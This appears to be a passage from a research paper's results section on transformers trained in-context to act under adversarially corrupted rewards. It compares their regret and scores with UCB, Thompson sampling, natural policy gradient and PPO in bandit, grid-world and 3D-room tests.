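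Training runs on 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. In every round, the attackers learn to reduce the agent's true reward, and the agent learns to predict the best action from the corrupted record. The table shows regret in the five-action bandit test. Each attacker was trained against the algorithm in its row and corrupted 40% of rewards.

| Learner | Under attack | Without an attack |
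|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained transformer | 24.2 | 13.0 |
| Same transformer without adversarial training | 59.4 | 11.5 |
| UCB with trimmed averages | 82.5 | 15.8 |
| Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method | 94.3 | 8.7 |

The transformer's main advantage is that its training covers the kinds of task it will face, so it can disregard rewards that would be implausible in any of them. Ordinary algorithms start without this information, which makes the comparison uneven. The transformer's training also required the correct action for each task. Replacing that action with the second-best one 30% of the time raised regret under attack to 41.2.

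The agent was less robust to attacks unlike those in its training. The attackers in the table gave each action a fixed false bonus or penalty. Against an attacker that adapted to the agent's behaviour during the task, regret rose from about 23 to 88.1, no better than UCB with trimmed averages. A version trained against adaptive attackers kept its regret to 37.1, but its regret without an attack was higher, at 21.3. When the false bonuses and penalties were random, the original version had a regret of 38.7, compared with 31.8 for UCB with trimmed averages.

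Results were closer in tasks with several states. In the small grid world, the adversarially trained transformer scored 242.2 under attack, compared with 228.9 for the natural policy gradient. Adversarial training lowered the transformer's score without an attack from 306.8 to 267.4. In a simulated 3D room, the adversarially trained transformer scored 104.8 under attack and PPO scored 83.5, but the results varied widely between runs.

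In all these tests, the chance of corruption stayed the same throughout each task. If an attack stopped halfway, the false rewards would remain in the context, much as poisoned transitions remain in a replay buffer, and the agent would have to learn to discount them.
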